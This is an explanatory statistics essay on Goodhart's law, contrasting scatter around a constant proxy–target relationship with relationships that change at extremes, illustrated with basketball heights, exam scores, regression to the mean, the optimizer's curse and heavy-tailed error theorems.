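# When the highest scorers are not the best: scatter around a constant relationship versus a relationship that changes at extremes

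## Two reasons a good measure can fail at the top

A proxy is a quantity that people measure and select on in place of a target, which is the thing they care about but cannot readily measure. For example, a university that wants able students but sees only their exam grades admits them by grade. Such a proxy can work well over most of its range and still fail at the very top, where the highest scorers do not have the most of the target. People usually call this problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control.

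The highest scorers on a proxy can disappoint for two reasons. The proxy may be imperfect to the same degree at every value, so that an extreme score partly reflects error. Or the relationship between proxy and target may change at high values, so that more of the proxy no longer brings more of the target, or even brings less. A list of top scorers looks much the same in both cases, but the highest scorer is still the best bet if error is the only problem, and may be a bad one if the relationship has changed.

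### Height as a proxy

A basketball scout might know only the heights of a group of men. He uses height as a proxy (M) for basketball ability, his target (G).

To compare the two, he needs a common scale. He can use the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a case from the average. American men aged 20 and over average 68.9 inches, just under 5 ft 9 in, according to *Anthropometric Reference Data for Children and Adults* (Fryar, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a report from a federal health survey. With the standard deviation rounded to 3 inches, a seven-footer is five standard deviations above the average man. The average player in the National Basketball Association (NBA), who is 6 ft 7 in according to Sports Illustrated's *What's the Average Height of an NBA Player in 2025?*, is a little over three above.

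Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two quantities follow a straight line. If the correlation between height and ability were 1, height would determine ability exactly. A correlation of 0 would mean that taller men had no straight-line tendency to play better or worse. Among men in general, the correlation is positive but well below 1.

The average ability of men at a given height is an example of the average target at a given proxy value, written E[G|M]. Plotted against height, it forms a curve. Scatter is how far individual men fall from that average. Of two men who are both 6 ft 8 in, one may play professionally while the other plays badly. If height and ability follow a joint normal distribution (the two-variable version of the bell curve), the plot is a straight line. With a correlation of 0.5, men four standard deviations above average in height are on average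 two standard deviations above average in ability, and their ability varies around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.87. The slope is the same at every height, which is what a constant relationship means.

Rough figures on height and playing in the NBA show that a steep curve can go with wide scatter. Marginal Revolution's *What percentage of 7-footers are in the NBA?* (2012) relays an estimate that 17% of American men aged 20 to 40 who reach seven feet play in the NBA, against 0.07% of those between 6 ft 6 in and 6 ft 8 in. The taller group's chance is about 240 times as high, yet five in six seven-footers are not in the league. Nobody keeps a count of seven-footers, so the estimate is extrapolated from national height statistics, which imply that there are fewer than 70 in that age range. A separate calculation by FanSided (2017), which allows an inch for the shoes in official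 heights, gives about 19% for American men of 6 ft 10 in or more. The two estimates are not quite consistent, since the lower cut-off should give the lower chance, but they are of the same order of magnitude.

FanSided's model also estimates that a man who is truly 6 ft 10 in needs a combined score for athleticism and skill about 0.84 standard deviations above the average for his height to reach the NBA, and that a shorter man needs more. NBA rosters are therefore misleading, because taller players in the league tend to have less athleticism and skill than shorter ones, even if these qualities are unrelated to height in the general population.

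### Why the tallest are not the best

Gregory Lewis began his 2014 blog post *Why the tails come apart* by observing that height predicts performance in basketball, yet many thousands of American men who are taller than the average NBA player do not play in the league. He saw the same pattern in tennis, where the fastest serves on record do not belong to the best players of their time, and in income, where the highest earners are very clever but not the cleverest.

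His first candidate answer is "too much of a good thing". Height may help up to a point, beyond which a man loses more in agility than he gains in reach. This is a reversal, meaning that the curve turns down. It would hardly affect a correlation over the whole population, because so few people are tall enough to be past the turn.

A good measure can also fail at the top when the relationship stays constant, because of the scatter around it. If height and athletic ability are positively but imperfectly correlated, plotting a large group of men with height on the horizontal axis and ability on the vertical axis gives something like an ellipse. Because the ellipse is rounded at its upper right, the man furthest to the right (the tallest) is generally not the man nearest the top (the best). Ability also depends on strength, agility and coordination. The tallest man is likely to be fairly ordinary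 in these, while the far more numerous men who are merely very tall include a few who are exceptional in them.

Lewis guesses that hidden trade-offs are common, so he does not dismiss the first explanation. He thinks the second is more general because the pattern appears nearly everywhere. The tallest people are not the heaviest, and the cleverest parents do not have the cleverest children. It would be odd if each such pair had its own explanation involving too much of something. One of his plots compares a baseball's speed as it leaves the pitcher's hand with its speed over the plate. The balls that leave the hand fastest are not the fastest over the plate, and it is hard to see what leaving the hand "too fast" would mean. He then builds a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent of each other, and there are no trade-offs, but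 the cleverest people are still not the richest.

The toy model shows that a mismatch at the top does not require a reversal in the relationship. It cannot rule out a reversal in any given case, and Lewis offers no data that would rule one out for basketball. The ellipse appears only in a large sample, and a tighter correlation requires a larger one. In one of his own examples, data on the geyser Old Faithful, the scatter comes to a point at the top, though he suspects an outlier is the cause.

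The post mixes up the correlation r and its square. Lewis says that an R-square of 0.5 turns four standard deviations on the predictor into an expected two on the outcome, and that it accounts for half the variance (the square of the standard deviation). But the expected outcome depends on r, while r squared gives the share of variance. An r of 0.5 turns four standard deviations into two and accounts for a quarter of the variance. An R-square of 0.5 means an r of about 0.71, which turns four standard deviations into about 2.8.

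The tallest players tend not to be the best, but this is only a tendency. Sports Illustrated's *Tallest NBA Players of 2025–26 (and All Time)* counted 42 players of seven feet or more on that season's rosters, the tallest being Victor Wembanyama at 7 ft 4 in. He came third in the vote for Most Valuable Player (MVP) and won the defensive award unanimously, according to TSN's *The NBA's Wembanyama era is clearly underway* (2026). Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, who is shorter, won MVP, according to CBS Sports' *Shai Gilgeous-Alexander named MVP*. By December, Air Alamo's *Victor Wembanyama finally sits atop the MVP ladder* (2026) ranked Wembanyama first among candidates for the next award. Scatter around a constant relationship makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that the tallest player is also the best. Such a match would be more surprising if the relationship reversed steeply from a point well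 below 7 ft 4 in, though one player cannot establish the shape of a curve.

### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Lewis's two answers closely match two of the categories in *Goodhart Taxonomy* by Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He distinguished at least four ways a proxy fails under selection. Two of them, causal and adversarial, involve someone acting on the proxy or gaming it. The other two, regressional and extremal, require only selection.

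MIRI's *New paper* (2018) defines regressional Goodhart as the effect by which selecting on a proxy selects for both the target and the difference between the proxy and the target. In the simplest model, M = G + e, where M is the proxy, G is the target and e is random error. A case with a very high M probably has a high G and probably a high e, so its G will tend to fall short of its M. Height and ability have no common unit, so Garrabrant compares ranks: a typical member of the tallest 1% has less ability than a typical member of the most able 1%. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that this effect "cannot be avoided", because every inexact measure has it.

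Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches proxy values where the relationship seen earlier no longer holds. Garrabrant reasons that people learn a relationship from ordinary cases, and cases with an enormous M may differ from those in kind. Because extreme cases are also rare, they can have very little of the target without much effect on the overall correlation. A strong correlation in the observed range is therefore poor evidence about what happens beyond it.

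He illustrates both with basketball. For the regressional type, the best player at the time of writing was only 6 ft 3 in, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. This compares one random man with the best of many millions, so it demonstrates scatter and is not evidence against preferring taller players. A scout choosing between a random seven-footer and a random man of 6 ft 3 in, knowing only their heights, should take the seven-footer. Lewis gives the same advice for his toy model, with men of 6 ft 11 in and 6 ft 4 in.

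The extremal example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 ft 11 in. A pituitary disorder caused his height, and he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. By the figures above, he was nearly 13 standard deviations taller than the average man. If the correlation between height and ability were 0.5 and the relationship stayed linear, men of his height would average more than six standard deviations above the mean in ability, a level that about one person in nine billion reaches. Wadlow would have struggled to play at all. Ordinary scatter, with a standard deviation of 0.87, does not produce so large a gap between predicted and actual ability. A much weaker correlation would shrink the gap, and he is only one man, so the better evidence is medical: the disorder that made him so tall also did the damage. The second-tallest man on record, John Rogan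 at 8 ft 9 in, could not stand or walk. Wadlow's height had a different cause from that of most tall men, and when a different process takes over beyond some value, the change is called a regime change.

The two mechanisms lead to different expectations:

| | Imperfect proxy, constant relationship (regressional) | Changed relationship (extremal) |
|---|---|---|
| The curve, E[G\|M] | A straight line with one slope throughout | Flattens (saturation), turns down (reversal) or gives way to another line (regime change) |
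| Scatter around it | The same width at every proxy value, in the normal case | No fixed pattern; it may widen, narrow or stay as it was |
| Selecting harder | The average target keeps rising, by less than the proxy does | Gains shrink, stop or become losses; a moderate cut-off can beat an extreme one |

Real cases seldom fall entirely into one column. Any imperfect proxy has the regressional effect, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that the forms often occur together. Since some scatter is there anyway, the practical problem is to find out whether the relationship also changes at the extremes.

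### Constant in what respect?

The distinction between a relationship that stays the same and one that changes is ambiguous, because several aspects of a relationship might stay the same, and some can change while others do not.

First, a measure can fail at the top even when its errors follow the same rule at every level. Suppose a clerk who types men's heights into a database makes a wild mistake once in ten thousand entries, as often for short men as for tall ones. Nearly every entry above eight feet will be a mistake, and the men recorded there will be of ordinary height. Average true height therefore rises with recorded height and then falls back at the top, even though recorded height equals true height plus error throughout. This requires heavy-tailed errors, meaning that extreme ones are much more common than under a normal distribution. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post on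 the regressional type of Goodhart's law, concludes that one should not select too hard when errors are heavy-tailed, but can go "full speed ahead" when they are light-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) likewise prove that the strength of Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal.

The scatter can also change while the average relationship stays the same. If men above 6 ft 10 in varied twice as much in ability as shorter men, but average ability still rose with height along the same line, taller men would still be better on average, but picking any one of them would be riskier.

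The underlying causes are a third thing that could stay constant. Enlarge a body by 10% in every direction and it weighs 33% more, but the cross-section of its bones grows by only 21%. That geometry applies at 5 ft 9 in as much as at 8 ft, and it may well make the curve for basketball ability flatten and then fall as height increases. A scout who had seen only men under 6 ft 6 in might fit a straight line, find it accurate, and be wrong about giants, even though the same physical laws apply to them. Manheim and Garrabrant still count such a case as extremal. A claim that a relationship holds constant up to the extremes could therefore be about the average curve, the error rule or the causes that produce both.

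## How the top scorers fall short when the relationship never changes

The highest scorers fall short even when the average curve, the error rule and the causes behind them are the same at every score. For example, the university that admits students on exam results wants to select for ability, G, but an applicant's score, M, equals ability plus an error, e, for luck on the day.

### How much of a high score is luck

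Let ability and luck be independent and normally distributed, each with an average of zero. Ability has a variance of 1, and luck has a variance of 0.5625 (a standard deviation of 0.75). Variances of independent quantities add, so the score, which is ability plus luck, has a variance of 1.5625 and a standard deviation of 1.25.

The covariance of two quantities measures how far they move together. For score and ability it equals the variance of ability, 1, because luck does not move with ability at all. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, 1 / (1 × 1.25) = 0.8. Dividing it by the variance of the scores gives the slope of the average curve, 1 / 1.5625 = 0.64. So:

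E[G|M] = 0.64M

With normal distributions this line is exact at every score, however high.

An applicant who scores 5, four standard deviations above average, could have an ability of 5 and no luck either way, or an ability of 3.2 and luck worth 1.8. The second combination is about 90 times as likely, even though it requires a lot of luck, because an ability of 5 is so rare. Stark's *The Regression Effect*, a passage from an online statistics course, explains that a very high score can come from someone even abler who had bad luck or someone less able who had good luck, and that there are more people of the second kind because most people are near the average.

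A score two standard deviations above average is 2.5, and applicants with that score have an average ability of 1.6, which is 0.9 below their score. At four standard deviations, the score is 5 and the average ability is 3.2, which is 1.8 below. At both levels, individual abilities vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.6, because the variance in ability that the score doesn't explain is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. About 93% of applicants who score 2.5 have less ability than their score indicates, as do nearly all of those who score 5.

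The shortfall has doubled because the score is higher and luck makes up 36% of it on average at both levels. The larger shortfall can be mistaken for a measure breaking down at the top.

The same pattern appears in medical data. In a talk on regression towards the mean, the medical statistician Martin Bland (2004) used figures for the placebo patients in an Australian trial that admitted people with mildly raised blood pressure. The patients were grouped by their diastolic pressure (the lower of the two usual figures) at screening. During the trial, average pressure fell by 5.0 in the group that averaged 97.0 at screening, by 7.4 in the group that averaged 101.9, and by 9.2 in the group that averaged 106.7. Bland thinks the placebo itself is unlikely to have caused these falls. Patients with higher pressure at screening still had higher pressure during the trial, by 0.5 to 0.6 units for each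 extra unit, as they would if the relationship were roughly a straight line. Three groups that span ten units are weak evidence about really extreme readings, but the shortfall grows across them without any obvious bend in the relationship.

### The best of many against the best of few

In his argument from group size, Lewis estimated that if ten people are four standard deviations above average on some factor, around 500 are three above. The exam shows how two such groups compare.

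The 500 applicants at +3 score 3.75 and have an average ability of 2.4. The ten at +4 have an average of 3.2. The best of 500 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.04 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above. One standard deviation of ability within each group is 0.6, which gives:

- best of 500 at +3: 2.4 + 0.6 × 3.04 ≈ 4.2
- best of 10 at +4: 3.2 + 0.6 × 1.54 ≈ 4.1

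The larger group contains the most able of the 510 people about six times in ten, although its average ability is 0.8 lower. But if the university draws one person at random from each group, the one from the +4 group is more able about 83% of the time.

The result depends on the correlation. In Lewis's toy model, the correlation between intelligence and wealth is about 0.71, and the larger group wins more clearly, by about 4.3 to 3.9. At a correlation of 0.9, the larger group loses, by about 4.0 to 4.3. The two groups tie at a correlation of about 0.83. Lewis's figure of 500 people in the larger group is also a little high, because a normal curve has about 33 people at +3 for each one at +4. With 330 people instead, the two groups are almost level, at 4.15 and 4.12.

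If there are enough slightly lower scorers, their numbers can outweigh their lower average ability, so the ablest person may be among them, though not necessarily. How many it takes depends on the scatter.

A similar calculation covers a university that admits only its highest scorer. The table gives average results for pools of different sizes.

| Applicants | Highest score | Ability of the highest scorer | Shortfall | Ability of the ablest applicant |
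|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 4.9 |

As the pool grows, the highest scorer's ability falls further below both their score and the ability of the most able applicant. The university still gains each time the pool grows, since the ability of the person it admits rises from 1.2 to 3.9. Majka and El-Mhamdi, two theorists of Goodhart's law, classify such cases as benign.

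### Why scores predict little among the elite

Suppose the university admits the top 1% of applicants by score and then measures their ability directly. The correlation between score and ability is 0.80 among all applicants but only about 0.38 among those admitted. A researcher who sees only admitted students might wrongly conclude that the exam stops working at high levels.

The average curve has not changed, however. Among the top 1%, each extra point on the exam still goes with 0.64 more ability, and the scatter around the line is still 0.6. But the standard deviation of the scores falls from 1.25 to 0.39, because the cut removes everyone below it. A correlation compares the variation that the line accounts for with the total variation, so it falls when the scores are closer together and the scatter stays the same.

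The top is not special in this respect, as other slices of the same applicants show.

| Applicants compared | Correlation of score and ability | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Top half by score | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Top 10% by score | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Top 1% by score | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Middle 10% by score | 0.10 | 0.64 |

The correlation is lowest in the middle, where the scores lie closest together, even though the relationship is the same there. A weak correlation among the top scorers is therefore no evidence that the relationship has changed. It is also no reason to drop the exam, which mainly served to separate the admitted students from the 99% of applicants who are missing from the comparison.

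The slope stays at 0.64 only because the group was selected by score. If someone selected the top 1% by ability instead, the slope of ability against score would fall to about 0.15, again with no change in how the exam works. The same problem arises with NBA players, so a nearly flat line between height and ability among professionals would be little evidence about the line among men in general.

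### Two lines through the same points

"The highest scorers are not the best" and "the best are not the highest scorers" are separate facts, each with its own regression line, though they sound equivalent.

The line used so far gives the average ability of people with a given score, and the other line gives the average score of people with a given ability. The slope of each line is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the predicted quantity and divided by the standard deviation of the other quantity (Bland and Altman, 1994, *Statistic Notes*). The slope is 0.8 × 1 / 1.25 = 0.64 for predicting ability from score, and 0.8 × 1.25 / 1 = 1 for predicting score from ability.

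A slope of 1 means that very able people's scores equal their ability on average. Luck is as likely to hurt them as to help them, because they weren't selected for luck. They still tend to miss first place. The most able of a million applicants has an ability of about 4.9 and an average score of 4.9, but that score is only 3.9 standard deviations above the mean because scores vary more than ability. About 50 applicants score higher, nearly all of them less able people who were lucky. Likewise, the highest scorer has an average ability of 3.9, and about 50 applicants are more able than that.

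Both lines appear in the data that gave regression its name. In 1886 Francis Galton published the heights of 205 sets of parents and their 913 adult children. He averaged each couple's heights, and these averages had the same mean as the children's heights, 68.2 inches. Bland and Altman report that parents between 70 and 71 inches had children who averaged 69.5 inches, while children between 70 and 71 inches had parents who averaged 69.0. A hereditary pull towards the average could explain why tall parents had shorter children, but not why tall children had shorter parents. The effect appears in both directions because parents' and children's heights are imperfectly correlated.

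Stark supposes that the correlation between spouses' IQ scores is 0.7. The scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of about 15. Women with an IQ of 150 then have husbands whose IQs average 135, but men with an IQ of 135 have wives whose IQs average 124.5, not 150. Both averages are right because men with an IQ of 135 whose wives have an IQ of 150 are a small and unusual part of all men with an IQ of 135.

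Confusing the lines leads people to see a changed relationship where there is none. Bland (2017), in *Errors of Measurement*, describes several studies that asked people their weight and then weighed them. The slope of reported weight against measured weight was less than 1, so the researchers concluded that heavy people understate their weight and light people overstate it. Bland points out that random error alone would give the same slope, even if everyone reported honestly. He adds that plotting measured weight against reported weight would also give a slope of less than 1, which would suggest the opposite conclusion.

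### Choose the highest score, but do not believe it

Like the scout choosing between two heights, the university should still take the highest scorer, because the line slopes upwards throughout. *Goodhart Taxonomy* adds that anyone who also wants to estimate the target's true value should calculate its expected value given the proxy.

For a score of 5, this means multiplying by 0.64 to get an expected ability of 3.2. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls an estimate towards the average. Every score here shrinks in the same proportion, so the rankings stay the same, but the adjustment affects what the university should promise its teachers or what an investor should budget.

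To shrink the scores correctly, the university needs to know how much ability varies and how much luck varies. It may not know this, because the scores alone show only the total variance. If the variance of ability were 0.5 instead of 1, the right multiplier would be about 0.47, and the highest scorer's expected ability would be 2.4.

By giving a second exam, the university can learn how far to shrink the scores without observing ability. If luck has the same spread on both exams and the two sets of errors are independent, the correlation between the two scores is 1 / 1.5625 = 0.64, which equals the multiplier.

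Bland tested this on pulse rates. Each of 185 students had their pulse taken by two other students, and the correlation between the readings was 0.675. Students whose first reading was above 90 beats a minute averaged 100.2 on that reading, compared with 72.6 for the whole class. Multiplying the difference by the correlation gives a predicted second average of 72.6 + 0.675 × 27.6 = 91.2. Their second readings actually averaged 90.4. If pulse rates followed a bell curve, only about nine of the 185 students would be above 90, so this is a small test, but the linear relationship held at the top of the observed range.

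*Goodhart Taxonomy* proposes a more direct use of a second proxy: select people on one and estimate their ability from the other. The luck that raised their first scores doesn't affect their second, so the average second score of the people selected equals their average ability. This method doesn't require knowing any variances or assuming normal distributions. Machine learning researchers do the same when they set aside some data to test a system after training it on the rest.

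For a single applicant, the second score alone typically misses true ability by 0.75, while the shrunken first score misses by 0.6 if the university has the variances right. Using both scores together reduces the typical error to 0.47. The second score works best for judging admitted students as a group, because the errors average out and the method requires no assumption about the spread of ability. It stays unbiased only if nobody selects on it, so a university that admits the top scorers on the second exam will need a third exam for an unbiased score.

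The errors in two readings are also not always independent. Bland recommends that medical trials which admit patients above some cut-off take one reading to decide who enters and another, on a different occasion, for the analysis. Two readings from one visit may share an error, caused for example by the patient's nervousness that day. Some patients will be below the cut-off on the second reading. Bland expects some researchers to find this disconcerting, but it does not mean that the trial admitted the wrong people.

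A control group is another way to deal with this problem. In the Australian trial, diastolic pressure fell by 12.2 units in patients on the active drug and by 6.6 in the placebo group. Anyone who looked only at the treated patients would have credited the drug with more than twice its effect.

### When options have different errors

The advice to choose the highest score depends on luck having the same spread for everyone. Suppose some applicants sit a less reliable exam, on which luck has a standard deviation of 1.5. To estimate ability from their scores, the university multiplies them by 1 / (1 + 2.25), or about 0.31. A score of 5 on that exam then implies an average ability of 1.5, while a score of 3 on the more reliable exam implies 1.9, so the university should take the lower scorer.

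A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post on choosing between uncertain estimates, gives a simple example in reply to a reader who asked whether correcting the estimates ever changes a decision. Ten boxes of gold coins each have an estimate of their contents on the lid. One box has an almost exact estimate, 50. The commenter made the other nine estimates by adding the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die to the true number, and they range from 36 to 60. The box marked 60 looks best, but each of those nine boxes holds 45 coins, so the box marked 50 is the one to take.

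In both examples, more of the proxy still means more of the target within each kind of exam or box, so the relationship neither reverses nor saturates. The mistake is to compare raw scores across kinds. In a mixed pool, the highest scores will come disproportionately from the least reliable measurements, so a curve plotted from the whole pool may flatten at the top.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse, the name Smith and Winkler (2006) gave it in *The Optimizer's Curse*. When an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased.

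In the simplest example, three options are all truly worth zero. The estimates of their value are independent and correct on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a manager who picks that option and trusts its estimate expects 0.85 on average and receives nothing. With 30 such options, the average disappointment is about 2. The equivalent on the exam is a pool in which everyone has the same ability and scores differ only by luck.

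The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ. The 2006 paper's numbers for this were too small because of a simulation error, and *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment, as first published | Average disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
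| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the gap is one standard deviation of error, the manager makes the right choice nearly three times in four but still overestimates the result by about half a standard deviation. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses this difference between the quality of a choice and the accuracy of an estimate in his blog post *The optimizer's curse*, writing that the curse "is not that the optimizer is making bad decisions" but that a naive estimate of the result will be too optimistic. A commenter compares it to a contract that goes to the lowest bidder, who has probably underestimated the cost and may lose money. Gelman agrees that this problem, known as the winner's curse, has a similar mathematical structure.

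Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior and rank the options by the result. A prior is a distribution, chosen before any analysis, that describes how the true values vary. In the exam, the prior is the normal distribution of ability, and the result is 0.64M.

If the prior is right, choosing the highest shrunken scores does not bring the curse back, although one reader of the blog post objected that it would, since shrinkage only produces a new batch of estimates. This follows from the two lines. Raw scores are correct on average among people of a given ability, which is the line with a slope of 1, while shrunken scores are correct on average among people with a given raw score. The university knows the scores but not the abilities when it chooses, so only the second kind of correctness protects it. The shrinkage has already taken into account all the information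 used in choosing the highest shrunken scores.

The proviso about the prior is serious, because the same exam score can give 3.2 or 2.4 depending on the prior. Another reader doubted that it is obvious which prior to use outside neat examples.

### Is this only regression to the mean?

The average shortfall of the top scorers is regression to the mean. *Goodhart Taxonomy* lists regression to the mean, the winner's curse, the optimizer's curse and Lewis's coming apart of the tails as examples of regressional Goodhart. All of them follow from a single straight line whose slope is less than 1 when both variables are measured in standard deviations.

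Regression to the mean describes the average ability at a given score, but it doesn't determine whether the top scorer is the ablest. If only two applicants take the exam, the higher scorer's expected ability is still 0.64 times the score, and that person is the abler of the two about 80% of the time. In a large pool, the average ability at each score is the same, but the highest scorer is much less likely to be the ablest, and the chance approaches zero as the pool grows. The correlation is enough to adjust a score for regression, but judging whether the top scorer is the best person also requires knowing how many rivals scored just below.

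A university that must choose on scores alone should take the top scorer, because average ability rises with score all the way up. If it can interview, it should also consider applicants well below the top score. To be about 95% sure of including the most able of a million applicants, it would have to interview roughly the top 2,000 scorers. That is a lot of interviews for a single place, but the exam still works well, since it rules out 99.8% of the applicants.

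*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* describes regression to the mean as something that happens whenever two paired measures are not perfectly correlated, and warns scientists against inventing causes for it. A reply, *Scientific Misunderstanding*, objects that saying scores changed "because of regression" only restates that they changed. It also objects to using a fact about groups to predict what will happen to one person, because the prediction depends on the group chosen. For example, we might expect the same male student to gain or lose weight depending on whether we compare him with all students or only with men.

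The point about explanation is fair where regression is the only explanation offered. In the exam, however, high scores contain luck, and selecting on the score selects for that luck. This is a cause, and a second exam can test the prediction that follows from it. The point about groups still holds. An applicant who scores 5 has an expected ability of 3.2 if she comes from the population described so far. If she comes from a selective school with an average ability of 1 and the same spread, her expected ability is 1 + 0.64 × (5 − 1), or about 3.6. Both estimates are correct averages for their groups, and the university has to decide which group applies to her.

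## How rare large errors bend the curve without any change of rule

In the university's exam, luck followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.75, so it almost never moved a score by more than three points. Real measurements also contain rare errors many times larger, like the typing mistakes in the clerk's database of heights. Such errors can bend the exam's curve too.

### One gross error in a hundred

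Suppose ability, G, still has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the score is still M = G + e. The error now has a standard deviation of 0.75 in 99% of cases and 10 in the other 1%. The odds of being in that 1% are the same for able and weak applicants, so the error rule is constant.

Among applicants with an ordinary error, average ability is 0.64M, as before. Among those with a gross error, scores have a variance of 1 + 100 = 101, so average ability is only M/101, or about 0.01 for each point scored. The university cannot see which kind of error a score contains. If q is the chance that it contains a gross one, then:

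E[G|M] = (1 − q) × 0.64M + q × M/101

| Score | Chance of a gross error (q) | Average ability | Average ability if gross errors never happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.9% | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| 3.8 | 11% | 2.18 | 2.43 |
| 5 | 77% | 0.78 | 3.20 |
| 7.5 | over 99.99% | 0.07 | 4.80 |

Gross errors make almost no difference up to a score of about 2.5. The curve peaks near 2.2, at a score of about 3.8, and then drops almost to zero.

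The drop occurs because most scores near 5 come from gross errors. In a pool of a million applicants, only about 11 score within 0.05 of 5 after an ordinary error, because that score is four standard deviations above average for them. About 35 score in that range after a gross error. Gross errors affect only 10,000 applicants, but their scores are so spread out that 5 is just half a standard deviation above average. Above about 4.6, a score is more likely to come from a gross error than an ordinary one, and scores with gross errors are almost unrelated to ability.

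The advice to take the highest scorer therefore fails. In a pool of a million, that person now has an average score of about 39 and an average ability of about 0.4, compared with 6.1 and 3.9 without gross errors.

A strict cut-off also fails. The average ability of people above a cut-off is highest, at about 1.63, when the cut-off is near 2.5 and admits the top 2.7%. Raising it to 3.8 lowers the average to 0.74, because people who score exactly 3.8 are fairly able but many who score higher are not. At a cut-off of 5, the average is 0.15.

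This error mixes two normal distributions, so its tails eventually fall off as fast as those of the wider one, and it is not strictly heavy-tailed. At scores so high that nearly all contain a gross error, the curve is M/101, so it bottoms out near a score of 6.7 and then rises slowly. It regains its peak at a score of about 220, which no applicant will reach.

### Too good to be true

Even careful laboratories make gross errors. In 1999, Japan's national measurement laboratory obtained a value for Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole, that was off by nine standard deviations (Bailey, 2018). Under a normal distribution, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a billion billion tries. The error came from imperfections in the silicon crystals the laboratory was studying.

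People often allow for gross errors without naming them. In *Too Much Good News is Bad News*, Cunningham (2024) gives the example of an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. A measured improvement of 2%, give or take 1%, is persuasive, but an improvement of 50%, give or take 1%, probably means that someone set up the experiment wrongly. He attributes this pattern to noise with fatter tails than the signal. As he notes, the true effects of product changes may be heavy-tailed, and ordinary sampling noise is normal. The noise has the fatter tail because people sometimes make mistakes in running the experiment.

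Cunningham also shows how to locate the downturn, using a result called Tweedie's formula. Let f be the density of the proxy, which shows how common each score is. If the target is normal with mean 0 and variance σ², then:

E[G|M] = −σ² × (slope of log f at M)

Under a normal distribution, scores thin out at an increasing rate towards the extreme, so log f gets steeper and the average target keeps rising. Where scores thin out at a decreasing rate, the average target falls. In the exam, it falls between scores of about 3.8 and 6.7, as scores with rare gross errors come to outnumber those with ordinary errors.

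Whether the curve recovers depends on how large the errors can get. Eric Neyman's *How much do you believe your results?* (2023) describes 2,000 hypothetical trials of health measures whose true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in half the trials and 3 in the other half, and the reader of a result does not know which kind of trial produced it. Expected quality dips between results of about 2 and 4, then rises again, because even the noisier trials carry some information. Neyman then draws each trial's amount of noise from a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail and no maximum, and the curve never recovers. Expected quality peaks at only 0.57, for a result of about 2.8, which is too low to place a measure in the top quarter.

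Cunningham traces the study of this behaviour to a 1961 paper by Bruno de Finetti on how a Bayesian should treat outliers. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review the theory that followed and warn that it does not yet cover models as complex as those in routine use. In social science, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) describe a simple model of selection with a similar shape, in which the average skill of the survivors first rises and then falls even though skill is unrelated to risk-taking.

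### What happens as the cut-off rises without limit

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, proved two results about the average target of everyone above a cut-off t, assuming that G and e are independent. One shows when selection eventually stops working, and the other when it keeps working. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a paper on training AI systems, repeats both results.

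For selection to fail, the error must be subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. If e₁ and e₂ are two independent errors, then for very large x:

P(e₁ + e₂ > x) ≈ 2 × P(e > x)

In words, the sum is very large almost only when one of the two is very large by itself. Log-normal and power-law distributions have this property. (Under a power law, the chance of exceeding x shrinks like a fixed power of 1/x.) The error's tail must also be heavier than the target's by more than a factor of t. Formally, tᵖ × P(G > t) / P(e > t) must go to 0 for some p greater than 1. If G also has a finite mean, then as t grows:

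E[G | M ≥ t] → E[G]

The people above the cut-off end up no better than a random draw from the whole pool. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the result is no worse than the baseline.

The proof compares the ways a case can clear a very high cut-off t. A huge G is far rarer than an equally huge error. With subexponential errors, a fairly large G combined with a fairly large e is also rarer than one enormous error. Nearly all the cases above the cut-off therefore have an ordinary G and an enormous e. Among them, a slightly higher G hardly improves the chance of clearing the cut-off, because the error's tail is so flat that an error of t − 1 is barely more common than one of t. So clearing the cut-off reveals almost nothing about G.

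The opposite result holds if the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential, so that P(e > t + 1) / P(e > t) goes to 0. Then, for any G that has a finite mean and no upper limit:

E[G | M > t] → ∞

Here each extra point of luck is harder to get than the last. A person with one more point of ability needs one point less luck to reach the cut-off, and when the cut-off is high enough, that advantage outweighs any shortage of able people. As the cut-off rises, the average ability of the people above it therefore eventually exceeds any given level.

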